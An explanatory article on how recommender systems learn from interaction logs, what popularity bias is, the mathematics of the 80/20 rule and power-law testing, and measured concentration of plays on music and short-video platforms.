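# Heavy-tailed popularity online, the 80/20 rule and popularity bias in recommender systems

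## How recommender systems learn from what users do

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a user from a catalogue too large to look through. An item is anything a platform can show, such as a song, video, product or post. The software works mainly from interactions, which are records of what users do with items, such as plays, clicks, purchases and ratings.

On most platforms, a small share of the items collects most of the plays or sales, and a small share of the users produces much of the activity. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because very large values are far more common than in a normal (bell-shaped) or exponential distribution. Many people know the pattern as the 80/20 rule or Pareto principle, the claim that about 20% of causes yield about 80% of results. The pattern matters for recommender systems because they train on this uneven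 data. Researchers say a system has popularity bias when it recommends popular items more often than their popularity, or the user's taste, would warrant.

### One listener, five songs

Take a music service with four listeners and five songs. Whenever someone plays a song, the service writes a 1 into a table.

| | Harbour | Comet | Lantern | Orchard | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
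| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Cleo | 1 | | 1 | 1 | |
| Dev | 1 | | | | 1 |

When Ana opens the app, the service needs to score the three songs she has not played to build her list. Collaborative filtering bases these scores on what people with similar recorded behaviour chose. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the method with a film viewer called Joe. The system finds people who liked the films Joe liked, counts which other films they liked, and ranks the film liked by the most of them first.

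The simplest version counts the songs Ana shares with each of the other listeners. She has two in common with Ben, one with Cleo and one with Dev. Each of them votes for the songs they have played, and the vote is weighted by that count. Lantern gets 2 from Ben and 1 from Cleo, so it heads the list with 3. Orchard gets 1 from Cleo, and Quarry gets 1 from Dev. When Ana plays Lantern, the service records another 1, and she now shares two songs with Cleo. Orchard rises to 2 while Quarry stays at 1, so Orchard will head her next list.

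The calculation used no information about the songs themselves, so the method works equally well for films or shoes. For the same reason, it cannot recommend a song that nobody has played yet, a limitation that Koren and colleagues call the cold start problem.

### Lists of numbers in place of neighbours

Real tables of user ratings are almost empty. GroupLens, the research group behind the film recommendation site MovieLens, publishes a data set of 32,000,204 ratings that 200,948 users gave to 87,585 films. The full table would have 17.6 billion cells, and the ratings fill about 0.18% of them. Many pairs of users have rated too few of the same films for a comparison of their rows to mean much.

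Matrix factorisation avoids this problem, and according to the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023), it became the preferred form of collaborative filtering soon after the mid-2000s. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their two lists, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, Ana has (0.9, 0.2), Lantern (0.8, 0.3), Orchard (0.3, 0.9) and Quarry (0.1, 0.8). Before Ana has played Lantern, its score for her is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Orchard scores 0.45 and Quarry 0.25.

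Training starts with arbitrary values for these numbers and adjusts them until the dot products come close to the recorded entries. If r is a recorded entry, p the user's list and q the item's list, training minimizes the sum of (r − q·p)² over the recorded entries plus a penalty on large values of p and q, so that the model does not fit a handful of entries too closely. In Netflix ratings, Koren and colleagues found that the first number in each film's list separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious drama with strong female leads. The second ranged from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

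One user's click can change the model's predictions for other users. Ana plays Lantern, so the entry is 1 where the model predicted 0.78, an error of 0.22. A common training rule moves each list a small step towards the other, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty, Ana's list becomes about (0.918, 0.207), Lantern's becomes about (0.820, 0.304), and the score rises to 0.82. The model uses Lantern's new list for every user, so if Dev's list is (0.3, 1.0), Lantern's score for Dev rises from 0.54 to 0.55, although Dev has done nothing.

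Koren and colleagues also give each item and each user a fixed term, so that a score reflects general appeal as well as personal taste. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more than average, and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 less, so the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. The dot product then covers only what is left, which is how well the film matches Joe's taste.

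### The cycle on a working platform

A large platform cannot carefully score every item each time someone opens the app, so it narrows the choices in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system in which one model generates candidates and another ranks them.

X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, with notes on each step. Candidate posts come from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. To find posts from the rest of the platform, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts with the highest dot products, as in the toy example. A larger network, built on the design of the Grok language model, then estimates the chance that the user will take each of several actions on a candidate, such as liking it, replying,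 reposting, clicking, blocking the author or reporting the post. The candidate's score is a weighted sum of these chances, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting.

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for a report (X's real weights may be quite different). A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.5% of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. A post with a 6% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0% of a report scores 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. The system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score, and keeps those at the top. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so the predictions rest on what users did before.

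The signals vary from one part of a platform to another. YouTube relies mainly on watch history for its homepage and mainly on the current video to choose what to play next. It also uses surveys in which viewers rate videos they have watched.

For a decade, large platforms used a "cascade" of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an industry-wide move towards generative models, which produce the codes of recommended items one after another, roughly as a language model produces words. Tencent's systems choose from tens or hundreds of millions of items, and each stage has a few tens of milliseconds to run. For part of its traffic, Tencent uses a new model that still scores each item separately, and elsewhere one model generates the whole list. Tencent adds knowledge from a language model to help with new users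 and rarely chosen items, where past behaviour gives little guidance. Everything else the models learn still comes from logs of what people did.

### Head, middle and long tail

The column totals in the small table at the start are four plays for Harbour, two each for Comet and Lantern, and one each for Orchard and Quarry. These totals already form a popularity curve. In a slightly larger example, ten songs sorted from most to least played have 35, 20, 15, 10, 6, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 plays, 100 in all. The curve drops steeply, then stays low and nearly flat. The steep part is called the head, the flat part the long tail, and anything between them the middle.

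Researchers draw the boundaries between head, middle and tail differently. Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023), in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, define the head as the top 20% of items and the tail as the bottom 20%. In the list of ten, the head is two songs with 55 plays in total, and the tail is two songs with 3. *Challenging the Long Tail Recommendation* (2012) counts interactions instead. Its long tail is the least popular items that together account for 20% of all interactions, which here means six of the ten songs. The song with 6 plays is in the middle by the first rule and in the long tail by the second.

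The gap is wide on real data. The following figures come from an older MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 users, a standard benchmark in this field.

- Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, set the head at roughly 20% of the ratings. That takes only 111 films, less than 3% of the catalogue. Their tail also holds about 20% of the ratings, and the middle about 60%.
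- By the rule of *Challenging the Long Tail Recommendation*, about 66% of the films are long tail.
- The tail of Mansoury and colleagues, the bottom 20% of films, holds almost nothing. *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (2019) describes a clean-up that dropped films with too few ratings, with a limit of 20. More than 600 films went, and about 0.4% of the ratings.

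A claim that a method "helps the long tail" can refer to two thirds of the films or to a small share that hardly anyone has rated, depending on where one draws the line. The 80/20 rule fits this data set only loosely. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) found that it takes more than 31% of the films to reach 80% of the ratings, and argued that the cutoff should depend on the catalogue.

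### What people want, what the log holds, what the system shows

Inequality can arise at three points that are easy to confuse. People may want some items much more than others, the recorded data may be more lopsided than what people want, and the recommendations may be more lopsided than the data.

Exposure drives the first two apart. Exposure is how often the platform shows an item to users, whether or not they choose it, and nobody can play a song that never reached them. A simple model, set out in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023), writes the chance of a click as the chance that the user saw the item times the chance that the item suits the user. Let the music service grow to 1,000 listeners:

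| Song | Would like it if they heard it | Service showed it to | Recorded plays | Share of these plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 300 | 900 | 270 | 79% |
| Lantern | 200 | 300 | 60 | 18% |
| Quarry | 100 | 100 | 10 | 3% |

Demand for the three songs is in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, but plays in the log are in the ratio 27 to 6 to 1. If the service now has one free slot per listener and fills it with the most played song, Harbour gets all 1,000 slots, so the recommendations are more unequal than either demand or the logged plays.

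The log alone is not enough to separate exposure from preference. Harbour's 270 plays could come from 900 listeners of whom 30% liked the song, or from 300 of whom 90% did. The blanks are just as ambiguous. Under the same model, if the chance of exposure is θ and the chance of a good match is γ, the chance that a listener who did not play a song had seen it is θ(1 − γ) / (1 − θγ). That is 86% for Harbour and 9% for Quarry. A blank next to a hit therefore usually means that the listener passed it over, while a blank next to an obscure song usually reveals little about the listener's taste, because they probably never saw it.

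A system that learns from plays must make some use of the blanks, the items a user has not played, because a table of nothing but 1s gives it no contrast to learn from. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) introduced a matrix factorisation that estimates a user's taste separately from their exposure, meaning whether they have come across an item. The data do not record exposure, so the model has to infer it. If a fan of alternative rock has never played certain Radiohead songs, the model assumes the fan has probably not come across them and gives those blanks little weight. Likewise, an unvisited restaurant in Las Vegas is weaker evidence of a New Yorker's taste than an unvisited one in New York. On four data sets, covering music listening, clicks on scientific papers, saved references and visits to places, the method matched or beat the standard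 one of the time.

The toy example also assumes that the service showed each song without regard to who would like it, whereas a working recommender tries to show people what they will like. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, that people also find things by search or through friends. Exposure also depends partly on position. Eye-tracking studies cited in the survey found that people look mostly at the first few entries of a list, so they may miss an item that is on the page.

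Star ratings have the same problem, since users pick what they rate. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of an online radio service to rate songs drawn at random. These ratings differed markedly from the ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, and many users reported that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Showing people random items is the cleanest way to learn what they think of things they didn't choose, but platforms do little of it because most random items are poor recommendations.

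In the MovieLens data reported by Abdollahpouri and colleagues, the 111 most popular ("head") films had about 20% of the ratings. They filled more than 74% of the places in the recommendation lists from one matrix factorisation method and more than 64% in those from another.

*A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) finds no single definition of popularity bias in the literature. Some papers use the term for skewed data, others for recommendations that favor popular items. The distinction matters in practice. Klimashevskaia and colleagues would not expect a balanced distribution in most applications, because some products are better or cheaper and some films appeal to more people. A platform that reflects these differences has done nothing wrong. The harder cases are those where the platform's own choices of what to show have skewed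 the data, and the next model trains on that data.

The first question is how unequal online behaviour is, among items and among users, and whether the "80/20" rule or a mathematical "power law" describes it. The second is how this inequality affects the recommendations people get, and how it could help someone manipulate those recommendations.

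## The mathematics of the 80/20 rule and how to test for a power law

The 80/20 rule and the power law both go back to Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied wealth and income at the end of the 19th century. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) opens with the usual story that Pareto noticed that 20% of the population owned 80% of the land in Italy. He also plotted the fraction of people who owned more than each level of wealth and described the curve with a power law. In a power law, the share of items above size x falls as x to the power −α, where α is called the tail exponent. When α is lower, the largest items hold more of the total.

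The rule owes its name to Joseph Juran, an American quality control engineer. As Juran (1974) recalls in *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa*, he saw in the 1920s that a few types of defect accounted for most of the defective goods in a factory. Later, when he visited General Motors, a manager showed him that the company's executive salaries closely matched one of Pareto's formulas. Juran called his observation Pareto's principle in the *Quality Control Handbook* of 1951. He later admitted that this was a mistake, because Pareto had studied only wealth and Juran himself had extended the idea to other fields. In the essay, Juran writes that a "relative few" contributors account for "the bulk" of an effect, but he gives no percentages.

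### The share of the top fraction

Suppose the share of songs with more than x plays is (m/x)^α, where the least played song has m plays. We can then calculate in three steps what share of all plays goes to the top fraction p of songs.

1. The top fraction begins at the number of plays h for which (m/h)^α = p, so h = m × p^(−1/α).
2. In a power law, the songs above any threshold h average h × α/(α − 1) plays. The average over all songs is therefore m × α/(α − 1).
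3. The top fraction's share of all plays is p times its own average, divided by the overall average. The α/(α − 1) terms cancel, which leaves p × h/m, or **p^(1 − 1/α)**.

The formula needs α to be greater than 1, because otherwise the average is infinite.

The top 20% hold 80% when 0.2^(1 − 1/α) = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives 1 − 1/α = ln 0.8 / ln 0.2 = 0.139, so α is about 1.16. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the exact value as 1 + log₄5, or about 2.16, because it uses the exponent of the density, as many authors do. The density describes how common items of exactly size x are, and its exponent is always one more than the tail exponent α, with which it is often confused. All exponents below are tail exponents.

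The top 20% hold 86% of the total if α is 1.1, 58% if it is 1.5 and 45% if it is 2. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) stresses that only one exponent satisfies the 80/20 rule, so even a perfect power law usually does not follow it.

A power law looks the same at every scale, so the rule also applies within the top group. If 20% of songs have 80% of the plays, then 20% of those songs (4% of the catalogue) have 80% of that 80%, which is 64%. Applying the rule once more, 0.8% of the songs have 51% of the plays. For the top 1%, the formula gives a share of 0.01^0.139, or 53%, which Taleb and Douady also report. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items have equal shares, to 1, when one item has everything. For a power law it is 1/(2α − 1), which is 0.76 at α = 1.16.

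### Different curves through the same point

Many other distributions can satisfy the 80/20 rule. The most important alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the number of plays follows a normal distribution. Its inequality depends only on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The share of the top fraction p is Φ(σ − z), where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction p of a normal distribution begins, and Φ(y) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below y. The top 20% begin at z = 0.84, and Φ(0.84) is 0.8, so for their share to be 80%, σ must be twice 0.84, or about 1.68. The top 1% begin at z = 2.33, so their share is Φ(−0.64), or 26%, about half their share under the power law.

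Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, uses a much simpler distribution that also satisfies the 80/20 rule. It has only two levels: each item in the top fifth has 4 times the average, and every other item has a quarter of it. The largest item is only 16 times the smallest, and he proves that no distribution can satisfy the rule with a smaller ratio.

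| | Power law, α = 1.16 | Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 50% | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Share of the top 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the top 1% | 53% | 26% | 4% |
| Share of the top 0.1% | 38% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The 80/20 rule is only one point on a curve, and both a power law and a lognormal can pass through it. The Gini coefficient hardly helps to distinguish them, since it is almost the same for both. They differ greatly at the top. On a service with a million songs where the 80/20 rule holds, the 1,000 most popular songs would get 38% of the plays under the power law and 8% under the lognormal.

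### Why 80 and 20 need not add up to 100

The 80 is a percentage of plays and the 20 is a percentage of songs, so they don't have to add up to 100. A power law with α = 1.5 gives a 58/20 rule. For wars, Taleb and Douady quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's "80:2 rule", which says that 2% of the wars caused almost 80% of the deaths.

Every distribution has one point where the two numbers in a rule like 80/20 add up to 100. Going down a ranking from the most played song, the share of plays covered rises from 0 to 100%, while the share of songs still to come falls from 100% to 0. The two shares must be equal at some point, and there the share of plays covered and the share of songs covered add up to 100%. Hippeläinen proves this in general, and it holds even when all songs are played equally, which gives a 50/50 rule. Finding that a platform follows a 75/25 or 70/30 rule is therefore not a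 discovery in itself.

He also argues that figures near 20/80 should be common in ordinary data. For exponential and normal distributions with 100 to 100,000 values, he calculates rules between about 15/85 and 29/71. His calculation finds how small a part of the range of values contains most of the observations, so these figures do not describe the share of plays or sales that the largest items hold. If the plays of songs followed an exponential distribution, the top 20% of songs would have 52% of the plays, and the balance point would be about 32/68. The top fifth would have 80% only if the distribution were unusually unequal.

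### Why top shares depend on the size of the sample

When α is close to 1, a few enormous values make up much of the total, and they are so rare that most samples miss them. Taleb and Douady measured this effect by drawing random samples from a power law with α = 1.1, for which the top 1% should hold 65.8% of the total.

| Sample size | Average share of the top 1% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
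| 1,000 | 40.5% | 16.0 points |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 9.3 points |
| 1 million | 58.1% | 8.5 points |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 4.6 points |

Even in samples of 100 million values, the top group's share is too low on average. An extremely large value in one sample cannot make up for the shortfall in others, because it adds to the total as well as to the top group's part of it, and the share can never exceed 100%.

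As a result, concentration can seem to rise as a platform grows, even if nothing about listeners or songs has changed except their number. The same paper proves that splitting the data lowers the measured figure. For example, the average of the top 1% shares within each genre, weighted by each genre's plays, is usually lower than the top 1% share of the whole catalogue and never higher.

The exponent of 1.1 is an extreme case. Taleb and Douady put the usual estimates for wealth at around 2, where the bias is weak, and the bias is also smaller for the top 20% than for the top 1%. But the 80/20 rule needs an exponent of 1.16, so any platform that follows it because of a power law is close to this extreme. Because a platform has a complete record of its plays rather than a sample, it can measure the share the top songs had last month without this bias. Comparisons between years or between platforms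 of very different sizes can still mislead, because the share would differ even if the same process had produced all the plays.

### Why a straight line proves little

Under a power law, the logarithm of the share of values above x equals a constant minus α times the logarithm of x, so the plot is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Since Pareto, researchers have plotted their data this way, looked for a line and read the exponent from its slope.

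Fitting a line to a histogram can badly misestimate a power law's exponent. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, generated a million random numbers from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and fitted a line to their histogram. The line gave 1.26, with a stated error of 0.02. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, did the same with 10,000 numbers and the same true exponent. Lines through their histograms gave exponents between 0.2 and 0.5, which would imply an infinite average, although lines through the cumulative curve came much closer.

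A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on these axes. The usual measure of how well a line fits, r², doesn't reliably rule out other distributions, because it is also high for many that are not power laws.

### The method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

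Their alternative starts with *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the exponent under which the observed values would have been most probable. For a power law the answer is a short formula:

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

Here n is the number of values and m is the lowest value at which the power law holds. For example, if five songs have 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 plays and m is 10, the natural logarithms of plays/m are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.92 and 2.08. They add up to 3.58, so α is 5/3.58, or 1.40. The standard error is roughly α/√n, or 0.62, so five songs are too few to distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from one of 2. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 values. The formula for α gave 1.500, with an error of 0.002, on Newman's million random numbers.

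Plays and clicks are whole numbers, so the formula needs a correction when m is small. Without it, the estimated exponent in a test on whole numbers starting at 1 was 3.46, when the true value was 1.5.

The next step is to choose m, the lower cut-off. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the method has to discard the small values. A cut-off that is too low distorts the exponent by including data that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cut-off, fit the exponent, and measure the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law. They keep the cut-off with the smallest distance. In their tests this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the cut-off.

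The best-fitting power law may still fit the data poorly. To test this, a computer generates thousands of artificial data sets, drawing values above the cut-off from the fitted power law and values below it from the real data. It then fits a new power law to each artificial set and measures the gap between the two. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law, since chance would rarely produce such a poor fit. A high p-value does not confirm the power law, because samples of only 100 values drawn from a lognormal or an exponential distribution also passed the test.

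The last step is to compare the power law with its rivals: the lognormal, the exponential, the stretched exponential (which falls off more slowly than an ordinary exponential), and a power law with an exponential fall-off at the top. For each rival, the log likelihood ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the power law assigns to the observed values, minus the same sum for the rival. It is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the rival does. A further test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is not, the data are not enough to tell which fits better.

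### Verdicts on 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets for which someone had proposed a power law. They rejected it outright for seven, including web hits, web links, earthquakes and the fortunes of the richest Americans. The other 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but in most of them at least one rival did about as well. These five include the data sets closest to online popularity:

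| Data | Number of values | Values above the cut-off | Tail exponent | p-value | Support for a power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each word occurs in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 0.95 | 0.49 | good |
| Citations of scientific papers | 415,229 | 3,455 | 2.16 | 0.20 | moderate |
| Copies sold of US bestsellers, 1895–1965 | 633 | 139 | 2.7 | 0.66 | moderate |
| Visits to websites by America Online users in one day | 119,724 | 50,981 | 0.81 | 0.00 | only with a fall-off at the top |
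| Links to websites, 1997 | 241 million | 28,986 | 1.34 | 0.00 | only with a fall-off at the top |

"Moderate" means that the power law fits but so do other distributions. For the bestsellers, the test favoured neither the power law nor the lognormal, while the stretched exponential did significantly worse. The data cover only books that sold at least two million copies, and the method used just 139 of those, so the fit doesn't show how the sales of ordinary books are distributed. With an exponent of 2.7, the top 20% of these 139 books would have 36% of their combined sales, far less than 80%.

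Website visits are the more informative case, because the first analysis of logs from about 60,000 America Online users had found a power law with an exponent very close to 1. Clauset and colleagues found that the lognormal fits clearly better than the pure power law, and that adding a fall-off at the top greatly improves the power law's fit. The fitted exponent of 0.81 is also evidence against a pure power law, which has an infinite average when its exponent is below 1. The top-share formula therefore does not work, and the curve must bend down somewhere.

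In general, Clauset and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell a lognormal from a power law. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files sent over the web, and even there the power law was a poor fit. They rated the support for a power law "good" only for word frequencies, and they could not rule out the lognormal there either.

### The case for the lognormal

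Sinha and Pan (2007), in *How a "Hit" is Born*, argue that most popularity data follow a lognormal, and that they look like power laws because researchers examine only the top of the distribution. On logarithmic axes, the density of a lognormal is a parabola, and a short enough piece of it looks straight. The larger σ is, the longer that piece can be, because each tenfold increase in x steepens the slope by 2.3/σ². If σ is 2, the slope changes by only 0.6 over a tenfold range, which is easy to miss in noisy data, but if σ is 0.9, it changes by almost 3.

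Looking only at the most popular items can change which distribution seems to fit, as a dispute about blogs shows. The writer Clay Shirky ranked 433 blogs by the number of links from other blogs and claimed that the links approximately followed a power law. A later study of more than 4,000 blogs, mostly political, found that a lognormal fitted much better.

Sinha and Pan fitted lognormals to whole distributions by maximum likelihood. The last two columns of this table follow from their values of σ and the formula for the lognormal's top share:

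| Data | σ | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of files from a MATLAB software site, one month in 2006 | 0.89 | 52% | 8% |
| US cinema income of films, 2000–2004 | 1.00 | 56% | 9% |
| Votes for films and TV series on IMDb, 2000–2004 | 1.09 | 60% | 11% |
| Links to blogs | 1.51 | 75% | 21% |
| Members of Yahoo business and finance groups | 2.00 | 88% | 37% |

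If these fits are right, the top fifth holds from about half to almost nine tenths of the total, depending on the kind of item, so no single figure such as 80% describes them all.

Sinha and Pan describe most of their lognormal fits as approximate and report no likelihood-ratio test against the power law, so their evidence for the lognormal is incomplete. They also fitted power laws to some data, such as the circulation of the top 200 US newspapers and daily visits to blogs. Their results and those of Clauset and colleagues can both be correct, because the two groups looked at different parts of the data. A distribution may be lognormal for most items and still have a power law at its upper end, as some studies of city sizes have found. The share of the top 20% depends on the shape of the whole distribution, while the size of the next big hit depends only on the upper end.

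The two curves also suggest different causes. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, while a process in which popular items attract more attention because they are popular can produce a power law.

### Comparing instead of testing

The goodness-of-fit test becomes less useful as the data set grows. Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013), in *powerlaw*, which introduces a widely available program for these calculations, argue that real data always contain some noise or imperfection, so with enough values the test will reject any theoretical curve. A power law may pass only because the data set is small. They recommend comparing several curves to see which describes the data best. This matters for online platforms, whose records run to millions or billions of interactions. The case against a pure power law for website visits still holds, because other curves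 also fit better in direct comparisons.

A more flexible curve will almost always fit better, and a lognormal has two adjustable parameters to the power law's one. Alstott and colleagues therefore advise considering only curves that some plausible process in the field could have produced. They also insist on comparing every candidate with an exponential first. If a power law doesn't fit better than the exponential, there is little reason to call the data heavy-tailed. In their example of people affected by US power cuts, the power law did not fit convincingly better. In their analysis of word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, a lognormal and a power law fit equally well.

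*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities calculated from a fitted law may agree with the data much less well than the law itself seems to. Its example is Pareto's law. People assumed that the law's exponent never changes, and argued from this that attempts to change the distribution of wealth were pointless. The shares in the table of lognormal fits above could likewise be less accurate than the fits suggest. Anyone with the full list of plays can avoid this problem by adding up the plays of the top 1% and the top 20% of songs instead of fitting a curve.

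## Counts of item popularity on music, video and shopping platforms

Few outsiders see a platform's full list of plays or sales, so most figures for inequality in online popularity come from partial counts. Economists began collecting these counts in the early years of online shopping to find out whether internet shops would spread sales over more products or concentrate them on a few.

### The long-tail debate

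Economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first studied books. A physical bookshop has room for only some of the titles in print, while an online shop can list nearly all of them. In 2003 they estimated what this extra variety was worth to buyers. In *From Niches to Riches*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, they conclude that people gain far more from finding products that ordinary shops do not stock than from lower prices online. Their example is Eric Clemons, a business school professor who read beer reviews online, moved from one unusual beer to the next and ended up buying a stout at $160 a case.

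Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, generalized the idea in the October 2004 article "The Long Tail" and later in a book. He argued that when storing and delivering a product costs almost nothing, the many niche products can together rival the hits, and that demand would shift towards the niche products.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, compared a retailer's online sales with its printed-catalogue sales. Online sales were significantly less concentrated, even when both channels offered the same products at the same prices, so a larger selection could not be the whole explanation. Customers' use of search and recommendation tools was associated with a larger share for niche products, which the economists attribute partly to searching being easier. This is a correlation, and customers with unusual tastes may simply search more. Field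 experiments on recommender systems are a better test of what the tools do.

Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School argued in 2008 that hits were becoming more important. In her data on music and video sales, the tail was getting longer, but the added titles were ones that hardly anyone bought, while sales at the top became concentrated on fewer titles.

The two sides also counted differently. Elberse defined the head as a percentage of all titles, whereas Anderson meant the titles that a large physical shop would stock. In a shop with 1,000 titles, for example, the ten bestsellers might have 30% of sales and the top 100 might have 63%. If the shop then adds 9,000 obscure titles that attract 5% of sales, the top 1% grows from ten titles to 100, and its share rises from 30% to about 60%. The share of the ten bestsellers falls from 30% to 28.5%. Concentration has therefore risen if the head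 is a percentage of titles, but fallen if it is a fixed number of titles.

Retailers seldom publish sales item by item. The fullest recent counts come from music and video.

### 253 million recordings

Luminate, which supplies data for the Billboard charts, counts streams by ISRC, the music industry's code for a single recording. Its *2025 Year-End Music Report* gives totals of 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion streams worldwide for the year.

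| Streams in 2025 | Tracks | Share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 554,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.3 million | 0.9% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 26.5 million | 10.5% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 40.7 million | 16% |
| 11 to 100 | 62.6 million | 25% |
| 1 to 10 | 65.2 million | 26% |
| None | about 55 million | 22% |

The last four rows total 224 million tracks, or 88% of the catalogue, each with 1,000 streams or fewer. More than a fifth of all tracks had no listeners.

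Luminate does not give total streams for every tier, but the tier limits are enough to calculate a maximum for the bottom and a minimum for the top.

1. If every track in the lower tiers had reached the top of its tier, the 40.7 million tracks would have had 40.7 billion streams, the 62.6 million 6.3 billion, and the 65.2 million 0.7 billion. The sum is 47.6 billion, or 0.9% of 5.1 trillion. The least-played 88% of tracks therefore had at most about 1% of the streams.
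2. Luminate reports that the 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams had 49.4% of the total.
3. Above 50 million there are 7,200 tracks with at least 50 million streams each, 4,900 with at least 100 million, 192 with at least 500 million and 29 with at least a billion. Together they had at least 975 billion streams, or 19% of the total.
4. The tracks with a million streams or more, 0.2% of the catalogue, therefore had at least 68% of all streams.

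The same method shows that music streams are much more concentrated than the 80/20 rule describes. Tracks with fewer than 100,000 streams can have had at most 14% of the total, so the 2.87 million tracks above that line, or 1.1% of the catalogue, had at least 86%. Reaching 80% of streams therefore takes at most about 1% of tracks.

The catalogue grew by 37.9 million tracks in 2025, and 86% of that growth was in tracks with 100 streams or fewer. The top 1% of the catalogue therefore grew from about 2.15 million tracks in 2024 to 2.53 million in 2025, so its share of streams would have risen even if nobody had changed their listening.

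Luminate's figures cover on-demand audio and may include some fraudulent streams. Both points affect the exact share of a given tier more than the overall shape of the distribution. Even if the bottom 88% had several times as many streams as the limit allows, it would still have less than a twentieth of the total.

### Kuaishou and Bilibili

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two Chinese video platforms in *Shorter Is Different*. Kuaishou is one of the country's largest short-video apps, and Bilibili carries longer videos, with a median length of 59 seconds against Kuaishou's 18. The data cover videos uploaded between 29 July and 12 August 2024 and the views each received in its first seven days.

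Under the top-share formula for power laws, each share in the table implies a tail exponent α = 1/(1 − ln S/ln p), where S is the share of the top fraction p. For Kuaishou's top 0.1%, ln 0.588 / ln 0.001 is 0.077, so α is 1/(1 − 0.077), or 1.08. If one power law described the whole curve, every row in a column would give the same exponent.

| | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 248.2 million | 4.7 million |
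| Gini coefficient | 0.977 | 0.959 |
| Share of the top 0.01% | 22.7% (α = 1.19) | 6.8% (α = 1.41) |
| Share of the top 0.1% | 58.8% (α = 1.08) | 28.9% (α = 1.22) |
| Share of the top 20% | 98.4% (α = 1.01) | 97.7% (α = 1.01) |

The exponents fall steadily down both columns, so neither curve follows a single power law. A power law that matches Kuaishou's top 0.1% would give the top 0.01% about 49% of all views, more than twice their actual share. The same kind of fit for Bilibili would give the top 0.01% about 19%, against an actual 6.8%, and the top fifth 75%, against 97.7%. The finite size of the catalogues could explain part of the gap, but refitting the power laws with a cap at the largest value expected for each catalogue's size still gives the top 0.01% about 47% on Kuaishou and 17% on Bilibili.

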